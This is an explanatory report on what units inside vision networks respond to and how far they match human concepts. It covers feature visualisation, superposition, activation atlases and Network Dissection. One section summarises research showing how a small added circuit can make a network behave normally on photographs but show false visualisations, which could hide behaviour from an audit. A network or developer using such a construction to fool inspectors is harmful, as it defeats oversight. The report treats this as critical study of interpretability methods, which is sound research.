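# Learned internal concepts in vision networks and how far they match human visual concepts

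## What vision networks learn, and what it means to match a human concept

A vision network is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs a label, a list of numbers summarising the picture, or another image. Engineers choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic steps rather than writing the network's rules themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the output scores well on a large collection of images. The network computes layers of intermediate numbers between the image and the output. Some of these numbers rise when the picture contains an edge, a stretch of fur or a dog's head, and researchers have spent years working out what each one responds to. They still disagree about how far these internal features match the concepts people use when they look at the same pictures.

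### From pixels to activations

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer computes new numbers from the pixels, the second layer computes numbers from the first layer's, and so on. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through the arithmetic for a single neuron. The neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A function called ReLU then changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, in this case 0.666. Another neuron in the same example has three negative weights, so its total is negative and its activation is zero.

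Most of the older vision networks are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights, the filter, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums form another grid, the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A filter's output across the whole image is a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for one position in the map. "Unit" here means either a neuron or a channel, whose output for each image is a number or a map of numbers. InceptionV1, a convolutional network that recurs throughout this literature, has over 5,000 channels in nine layers, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

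According to the same chapter, early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later layers to more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects and their parts. If such a network has a unit for hands, it is probably in a late layer, where it could take input from earlier units for skin, contours and fingertips.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding a filter across it. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 256-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives 256 of them. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and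 ends up summarising the whole image. In each layer, an attention step lets every vector take in information from every other, and then a small network processes each vector separately. A neuron in that small network gives one number per patch, so it too has an activation map, here 16 by 16.

The two designs differ in how much spatial structure is built in. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions. In a vision transformer, the position vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches during training. A hand 48 pixels across covers about three patches by three, and the design doesn't specify which of those nine patches touch.

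### The kinds of network

Classifiers learn from labeled images. The standard dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Training reduces the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class.

A self-supervised encoder is a network that learns, without labels, to output a vector that other programs can use. The best-known examples are Meta's DINO series. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, up from 1.1 billion in its predecessor, DINOv2. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives a small crop of an image, the teacher receives a larger view of it, and the student is trained to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. A second task hides some patches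 from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's vectors for them.

People still influence which images such a network is trained on. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million images for balanced coverage from some 17 billion in public Instagram posts. They added pictures resembling those in existing research datasets, and drew one training batch in ten from ImageNet, without its labels. Their training also showed that recognising that a picture contains a hand is partly separate from marking where the hand is, which matters for activation maps. As training went on, the network got better at classifying whole images, but its patch vectors got worse at marking out regions. This continued until they added a correction that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the network.

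A third group learns from images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs collected from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of image and text, and training raises the similarity of the vectors in the N true pairs and lowers it in the N² − N false ones. CLIP can then classify images without labeled examples of the classes, by comparing each image's vector with the vectors of the class names. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which keeps the two encoders but scores each combination separately as a match or a mismatch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning tasks and, for the last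 fifth of training, the student-teacher and hidden-patch tasks of the DINO line, which blurs the boundary between these groups.

Diffusion models generate images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a clean image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t runs from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. Text-to-image generators also give the network an encoded description.

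None of these training tasks specifies what the units in the middle of the network should respond to. Training computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A unit that fires on hands will form only if it helps with labelling, matching or noise removal, or is a by-product of something that does. Researchers name such units afterwards. SigLIP 2 comes closest to an exception, since one of its tasks is to caption marked regions of the image, but that task is scored on the captions and doesn't determine which unit, if any, represents "hand".

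### Features and concepts

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second is any property that people can understand, which excludes properties that a network has discovered but people don't yet understand. It would also make every feature understandable to humans by definition, which would assume an answer to part of the question this report examines. The third, which they prefer but admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This report uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a property of images that a network represents, either in one unit or in a direction across many units. A direction is a weighted combination of units. If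 "hand" lies along a direction, the layer's activations shift along it when a hand appears, and no single unit has to represent hands.

A concept is a category or property that people recognise and can apply to new images, such as "striped" or "hand". The literature also uses this term loosely. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) reports one definition under which a concept must be important to the model's decision. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) speaks of "machine concepts", which can be as foreign to people as the firing of neuron 1383. If "feature" is used only for what networks learn and "concept" only for what people recognise, whether a feature matches a concept is an empirical question.

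One obstacle is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the standard example, a unit in InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that no subtle shared property explains this, because images synthesised to excite the unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A unit that fires on dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both cases belong to one concept.

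A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

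A regular pentagon fits five feature directions into two dimensions, but the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully active, each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of 0.31. The two far directions give −0.81, which ReLU sets to zero. If two features on either side of a third are both fully active, the absent one between them gives a false reading of 0.62. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active together, which is plausible for things like hands that most pictures lack. Large networks have much more room because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

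Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, but Olah and colleagues describe a suggestive case in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit for cars, which responds to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to several unrelated features, from superposition, a way of storing features that may cause it. A network with more than enough dimensions for its features could still have polysemantic units if the feature directions didn't line up with the units. Whatever the cause, someone looking for the hand feature may miss it by inspecting units one by one. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions,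 are an attempt to avoid this problem.

### Legibility, agreement and structure

Suppose a researcher finds a unit or direction whose strongest responses all come from photographs of hands. Asking whether the network has the concept "hand" combines three questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the other two.

A feature is legible if a person can tell what it responds to. The hand feature looks legible, although the obvious name for a feature may be wrong. Olah and colleagues complain that debates about these networks lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. A feature that responds to pale parallel strips with creases would look like a hand feature in most photo collections. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests a stricter test, in which the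 person predicts the feature's value on new examples. A feature can also be legible when people had no prior concept for what it detects. Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth blur on the other, a useful cue to the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Few people have a word for this pattern, but anyone can learn to spot it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that are "human-understood" from those that are only "human-understandable".

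Agreement is whether a network groups and classifies images as people do, including unusual images. People apply "hand" to a pencil sketch of a hand, an X-ray of one and a fist in a mitten. A feature that responds to photographs of hands but not to the sketch is legible but narrower than the human concept. A feature can also be too broad and respond to a bunch of bananas. Ordinary photographs reveal little of this mismatch, because many different rules give the same answers on them. Agreement does not require legibility, since a network might sort hands exactly as people do using a thousand features that nobody can name.

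Matching a human concept also involves structure, meaning whether the network represents the parts and relations that belong to the concept. A hand has one palm and, normally, five fingers, with the thumb set apart from the rest. Someone shown a drawing of a hand with six fingers will still call it a hand, but will also see that something is wrong with it. A network that labels the drawing "hand" gives the same category as that person, but the label doesn't show whether the network detected the extra finger. The car unit in InceptionV1 captures a little structure, since windows above wheels is a relation, though not a count. Researchers have paid less attention to structure. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* observes that the concepts studied so far are only vaguely related to one another, whereas the symbolic tradition in AI defines a concept largely by its relations to others.

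The available evidence addresses different questions. Feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that strongly excites a unit, helps assess legibility, as do the natural images that activate the unit most. Natural images can be ambiguous, though. *Learned Features* gives the example of a unit whose top images all contain both a dog and a tennis ball, so nobody can tell which one it responds to. A synthesised image can separate them. Neither method provides much evidence about agreement, because both show a feature's strongest responses rather than borderline cases. Sparse autoencoders supply features that are easier to name, and tests with human observers measure whether the name helps people predict what the feature does.

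The direct evidence for agreement comes from giving people and networks the same images, especially images unlike the training data, and comparing their judgements. These comparisons usually test the network as a whole, so they may not identify which features produced its answers. Interventions help identify those features by changing a unit or direction and recording the effect on the output. Unlike a correlation, an intervention can show that the network uses its hand feature to classify a picture as containing a hand, but it does not show that the feature has the same boundaries as the human concept.

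Structure is the hardest to study by examining a network's units, because a finger count might be spread over many of them or be absent altogether. Image generators allow structure to be studied through their output, since any hand they draw has some number of fingers. Extra fingers are ambiguous evidence, because the network may lack information about how many fingers a hand has, or may have it and fail to use it while removing noise. A correct hand is also ambiguous, because a generator can draw five fingers by staying close to the many five-fingered hands in its training images.

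## Images synthesised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of an image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. If the unit detects hands, the resulting image should look like a hand. The method dates from 2009 and is also called activation maximisation.

### The algorithm

The program starts from an image of random noise and passes it through the network to get the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. It moves every pixel value a little in the direction of its gradient and repeats the procedure with the new image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

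x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η sets the size of the step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures of InceptionV1. The climb tends towards a local peak, where no small change to the image helps, so a second run from different noise may end in a different picture.

The researcher can choose f to measure a neuron at one position, a whole channel, or the sum of the squares of every activation in a layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used whole channels. Maximising the sum of squares increases the strongest activations most, so it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in the image. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, uses this objective. It usually starts from a photograph instead of noise and fills clouds and foliage with eyes and animal faces.

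For a classifier's output, f can be the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images from logits. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dumbbell" is often to remove evidence for the other classes, which does little to make the image look like a dumbbell.

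In practice nearly everyone adds a penalty. The program then looks for

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural in some specified way, and λ sets how much that counts.

### Why the highest activation looks like noise

Suppose a unit computes a plain weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel can range from −1 (black) through 0 (grey) to 1 (white). The sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is white and every pixel with a negative weight is black:

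xᵢ = sign(wᵢ)

The size of a weight doesn't affect how light or dark its pixel is in the best image. With four pixels and weights of 0.9, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.8, the best image is white, white, black, black, and the activation is 1.73. The two middle pixels contribute only 0.03 of that but are as stark as the other two, so the picture doesn't show which pixels affect the activation most.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values instead of four. If most of the weights are tiny and neighbouring ones differ in sign, the image that maximises the weighted sum is a speckle that varies from pixel to pixel. A deep network built from weighted sums and ReLUs behaves like a single weighted sum over small changes to the image. Thousands of tiny gains across the image can therefore add up to a huge activation without forming anything a person would recognise.

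The design of convolutional networks seems to make this worse. Many layers shrink their activation maps by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that each of these steps leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they don't fully understand the noise, but they connect it with adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice and that alter a network's answer.

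A penalty changes the outcome even for the four-pixel unit. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image becomes w/(2λ), provided that this stays within the allowed range. With λ = 0.5, the image is 0.9, 0.02, −0.01, −0.8, which equals the weights. The activation drops from 1.73 to 1.45, but the image is more informative because the two unimportant pixels are now nearly grey. However, a different penalty would have given a different picture of the same four weights, so the image also depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the unit.

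### Regularisers and what they add

Frequency penalties target the speckle directly. The most common, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images much more than smooth ones. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also remove sharp edges that the unit may respond to, so the softness of the finished image is little evidence of what the unit responds to.

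Random transformations favour patterns that still excite the unit after small changes in position, size and angle. Before each step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A speckle that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the unit when it moves, while a dog's ear still excites it. Because of this selection, the resulting image can't show whether the unit is sensitive to exact position or angle.

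A Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The program rescales the waves so that each frequency carries equal energy, which makes coarse shapes form early and fine detail grow slowly. The change of parametrisation doesn't alter the objective or its peaks, but a deep network has many local peaks, and a different route can end at a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't certain whether their version only sped up the climb or also acted as a hidden penalty.

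Whatever the reason, it stopped working on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found far more fine detail in the results than in ImageNet photographs. Their alternative, MACO, splits each wave into its magnitude r, meaning how strong it is, and its phase φ, meaning where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at the ImageNet average and optimises only the phases:

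φ* = argmax f( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) )

The inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹, turns the waves back into pixels, and the program averages the objective over random crops and added noise. The method draws on perception experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

MACO's pictures for the transformer carried over better to other networks. Six other classifiers assigned them to the intended class 48% to 84% of the time, against 25% to 62% for the Fourier method's pictures. The fixed magnitudes are a fairly weak guarantee of a meaningful picture, though, because random phases combined with natural magnitudes still give a meaningless cloudy texture. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise, the logit rose from about 5 to 11.7 and the pictures became less like photographs. They also concede that a picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature,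 a cue that the network uses but shouldn't.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build an image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 × 1 (a single coloured square) to 224 × 224, and optimise them all together. Applied to CLIP with random shifts and noise, this method produces recognisable images of volcanoes and winter streets. CLIP was never trained to generate images, so the result suggests that a good deal about how a scene looks can be recovered from an encoder. However, the images are optimised to match a text description, which tests the whole encoder rather than any single unit inside it.

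Learned priors produce the most realistic images, because the program searches only among natural-looking images that a trained generator can produce. However, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted, nobody can separate the unit's contribution from the generator's. If visualising a hand unit this way yields a perfect hand with five fingers, the fingers may come entirely from the generator, so learned priors provide poor evidence about structure.

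These methods do not help if a unit responds to several kinds of image and optimisation finds only one. One remedy is to optimise several images together, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare which channels are active together in each image, regardless of position, and penalise images whose patterns are similar.

In one case, a single synthesised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes visible. A diverse set of images for the same unit included some without eyes and some with curves bending the other way, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that happened to resemble dog fur. A diversity term, which pushes the synthesised images to differ from one another, can also mislead, because it sometimes introduces unrelated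 objects such as eyes. But for a polysemantic unit like the cat-and-car one, a diverse set can show the unrelated things it responds to side by side.

### What the pictures showed

The best-known result is InceptionV1's progression from edges and textures to parts and whole objects, which the synthesised images make visible layer by layer.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extends image synthesis from single units to the combinations of activations that occur when the network processes photographs. The procedure takes a million ImageNet images and records one layer's activations at one random position in each. A layout algorithm places the million vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The procedure then divides the map into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell and synthesises an image for the average. The synthesis objective rewards activations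 that are in the same proportions as the average, as well as large, because large activations in the wrong proportions could otherwise score well. Each cell's label names the class that its average vector most supports.

In a middle layer, the atlas has regions of animal heads, fur, and legs standing on various kinds of ground, with sand and water beyond them. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but a single cell in the last layer combines them and supports the class "sandbar". Similarly, the middle-layer evidence for "fireboat" comes from separate areas for windows, cranes and water.

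The same atlas contains a region of people, although ImageNet has very few classes for people. The cells there support "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", things that people hold or wear. So the network had formed something like a category for people with very few labels for them, presumably because it helps in recognising the classes that are labelled. This is only modest evidence for a match with human concepts, since it rests on what a person can see in the pictures and doesn't show where the network's category ends.

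Other cells suggest a mismatch with human concepts. Pictures of water with no animal in them support "starfish" and "sea lion". People also use context as a clue, but they don't consider the sea part of a starfish. The atlas also helps explain an error that a person would be unlikely to make, in which adding a picture of a baseball changes the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

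The atlas covers only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. Its averages can hide differences within a cell, and the flat layout distorts distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions. For instance, the smooth path on the map from one person to a crowd may not exist in the network.

The most famous mismatch comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post in which Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka published images synthesised for several of a classifier's categories. The dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The post suggested that the training pictures might never have included a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

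Feature visualisation is most useful in cases like this, where, as with the dog and the tennis ball, it separates what the network uses from what merely appears in the same photographs. The program drew an arm because arm-like pixels raised the score, so arms are part of the network's evidence for "dumbbell", even though people leave them out of the concept.

Although arms appear in the synthesised dumbbell images, the metal parts alone might be enough for the network to recognise a dumbbell lying on a rack. The network could also represent arms and dumbbells separately and add up the evidence, rather than confusing the two. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms without dumbbells, would settle both questions.

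Images synthesised with CLIP tend to include written words, roughly as that classifier's images included arms. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract the description "Optical Character Recognition" from their objective to stop the images from containing text that named what they showed. CLIP apparently scores an image with the word "volcano" written on it as a decent match for a volcano.

### Networks built to mislead

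The dumbbells suggest that the pictures can be informative. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether such pictures are reliable. They first found two ways to build networks that behave normally on photographs but produce false visualisations.

Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Two further units and a large constant k do the switching:

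B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

The classifier's output, E, is 1 for a photograph, so B is zero and A equals the feather unit. During feature visualisation E is 0, so C is zero and A equals the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, even though A responds only to feathers in photographs. The classifier easily distinguished the two cases, with 99.49% accuracy, because visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph.

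Geirhos and colleagues applied the same manipulation to every unit in the last layer, so that the image synthesised for each unit was one that had originally belonged to another. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the images synthesised for the units showed the *Mona Lisa*.

The second method, which needs no classifier, relies on synthesised images usually producing much higher activations than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a different network, ResNet-50, that stay at zero within the natural range of activations and dominate the response above it. The images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

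A company could hide part of a network's behaviour from a regulator's audit this way, if it knew which visualisation method the regulator would use. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because nobody trains them to have such circuits. But both methods rely on a difference between synthetic and natural images that exists before anyone tampers with the network.

### Do synthetic and natural images take the same path?

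Geirhos and colleagues then looked for that gap in an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good synthetic image of a cat should activate roughly the same units, layer by layer, as a photograph of a cat. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that the two images produced. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different classes.

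The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means a synthetic cat resembled photographs of cats about as much as photographs of cats resemble photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which covers the output units of one network and the 2017 version of the method. The researchers accept that low similarity in the earliest layers is not very surprising, since a synthetic cat has odd colours and textures. Low similarity in the middle layers is harder to explain. Units there supposedly detect parts such as paws and ears, so if a synthetic cat contained the parts that the network finds in real cats, the similarity should have appeared in those layers. The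 researchers advise using the pictures to explore but not as the sole confirmation of a claim, and running the same check on any new method. They add that passing it wouldn't prove a method reliable.

### What theory rules out

In the third part of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues examine mathematically how well a unit's activation on a new image can be predicted from the images that activate it most and least, together with its activations on both. The new activation must lie between those two extremes, so guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly identifying which extreme the activation is closer to. The same holds if the unit is known to be monotonic or convex.

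It also holds for the plain weighted sum. Suppose two units each read two pixels, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first unit and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. Both reach their maximum of 1 on an all-white image and their minimum of −1 on an all-black one, so perfect feature visualisation gives identical results. These images reveal only the signs of the weights, and the two units differ only in the sizes. If the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (−1), the first unit gives 0.8 and the second gives −0.8.

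A weighted sum of a single input is a straight line, so two points determine it. Constant functions are predictable too. Functions known to change very slowly as the image changes are the one partial exception between these and real networks, because it's possible to tell which extreme their value is nearer.

The theorem is easy to overstate. It shows that for any unit there is another with the same extremes and very different behaviour, but not that training tends to produce that other unit. It also covers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like random noise. A researcher who knows that InceptionV1 was trained on photographs and has a hundred of its units for comparison can make a better guess than the midpoint, but the picture alone doesn't justify that guess.

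### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO. The main change in other work is that some researchers no longer look for the highest activation.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) synthesise images whose activations inside the network resemble those of real images. They take 50 reference images, either from a class or from the image patches that most excite a unit. For each channel, they sort each reference image's activations over all positions from lowest to highest, then average the sorted lists across images. They then adjust the synthetic image until its sorted lists match these averages. If real dogs produce strong eye responses in only two places, an image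 covered with eyes doesn't match well, so the repeated patterns seen in older synthetic images mostly disappear.

In the VITAL study, CLIP was asked to name the class shown in pictures made from ResNet-50. It was right for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, close to the 69.1% for real photographs, but for only 12.9% of MACO's. Even ResNet-50, the network the pictures were made from, assigned just 29.4% of MACO's to the intended class. These results are hard to reconcile with the transfer scores of Fel and colleagues, which were above 80% for a related network. The two studies used different image sizes and networks, and such scores probably depend a lot on settings and on who runs the competing method.

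Because VITAL fits its images to real reference images, however, they inherit whatever the references have in common, including the grass behind animals. This reduces the advantage that revealed the dumbbell's arms. To counter this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighting made the stem fade and left mainly the cap. A person would want the stem in the picture, but the network seems to make little use of it. They describe this as a trade-off between making images understandable to people and keeping them faithful to the network.

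Sorting also discards position. The lists record how strongly a channel responds and over how much of the image, but not where, so two eyes on one side of a face can match as well as two eyes in the right places. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in some pictures, such as a Persian cat and a husky, and attribute it to the matching method. A misshapen animal in a VITAL picture is therefore no evidence that the network has not learned the right arrangement of parts.

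Diffusion models have meanwhile become the usual learned prior. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion produce images that excite the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that prompts can only reach what words can describe, which may leave out many features. They skip the prompt and sample images from

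q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image under a diffusion model, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the push. With β at zero the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they shift towards images that excite the feature. In practice the program adds a small uphill step to each denoising step.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of DINOv3, found with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, and kept activations at about the same level across the competing methods. Their samples scored 0.58 on one automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO. On a second measure they scored 6.78, barely ahead of the 6.75 for a prompt-based method. Neither measure tests whether an image accurately represents the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior built on natural images may favour naturalistic explanations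 and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

### The maximum and the ordinary response

Zhou and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "typical-set mismatch", and the linear unit shows how severe it can be. If each of the 150,528 pixel values has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, the best image reaches an activation of about 150. Images whose values are black or white at random produce an average activation of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the maximum is nearly 400 standard deviations above the average. This figure doesn't apply to photographs, because their pixels aren't independent, but the reason for the gap does. The maximum requires every small contribution to have the same sign, and in ordinary images the contributions mostly cancel.

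*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied feature visualisation to the inside of Stable Diffusion. One channel, whose activation is normally between 3 and 5, reached 14.3, and its image was a jumble of fur, eyes and paws. A feature from a sparse autoencoder reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Its image showed clear diagonal strokes, and the matching dataset images shared a diagonal composition, so an extreme image can still indicate the right property. But an image at 10.6 does not show what the feature contributes at 3. Another feature, whose images showed human figures, reached its highest activation at the denoising stage where it was least often prominent.

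Heavy regularisation doesn't bring the image back to the ordinary range in a controlled way. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 intermediate units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. MACO's images excited the units more than those photographs did only about a quarter of the time. Such an image falls somewhere between the maximum and a typical case, depending on the settings.

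Synthesised images don't show which inputs excite a unit moderately, which is most of what is missing for judging how well the unit matches a human concept. For example, an open palm could be the best image both for a unit that responds to every hand and for one that responds only to open palms facing the camera.

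## What single units respond to in natural images

Every photograph produces some level of activation in a unit, so a large set of photographs shows the moderate responses that synthesised images leave out. The simplest way to use the set is to rank the photographs by how strongly they activate the unit and look at the top few. A person then has to judge what those photographs have in common, which is slow for thousands of units and easy to get wrong. The Network Dissection method replaces that judgement with a score.

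### Matching units with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset called Broden for the original version of *Network Dissection*. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

The program passes every image through the network and records the unit's activation maps. It then finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Activation maps are usually coarser than photographs, so the program enlarges each map to the size of its image and marks every pixel above that level. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M, and the pixels with a given label are the concept's mask, L. The score, intersection over union, is the area that both masks cover divided by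 the area that at least one of them covers, with each area summed over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. The program gives each unit its highest-scoring label, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is so low that a unit can count as a hand detector when 92% of its mask lies outside hands and its mask misses 92% of the hand pixels. For example, if the unit's mask and the hand mask cover 1,000 pixels each and share 77, together they cover 1,923 pixels, and 77/1,923 is just over 0.04.

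But such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, the total is 200,000, and two randomly placed 1,000-pixel masks would share about five pixels. An IoU of 0.04 therefore strongly suggests that a unit has something to do with a concept, but it is poor evidence that the unit detects it.

The fixed size of the unit's mask also limits some scores. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely within it scores only about 0.1. The best scores are still well above the threshold. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found bus and aeroplane detectors scoring above 0.25 in two of the deeper networks they tested. They also report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

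### Detectors by layer and by training task

Zhou and colleagues studied a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that had learned to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They compared the program's labels with descriptions that people wrote after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. The table shows how many units people could interpret, by the kind of description they gave.

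| Kind of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

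In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable units respond to colours or textures, but only 35 of 194 do in the last. By the third layer, more units respond to objects than to any other type of concept.

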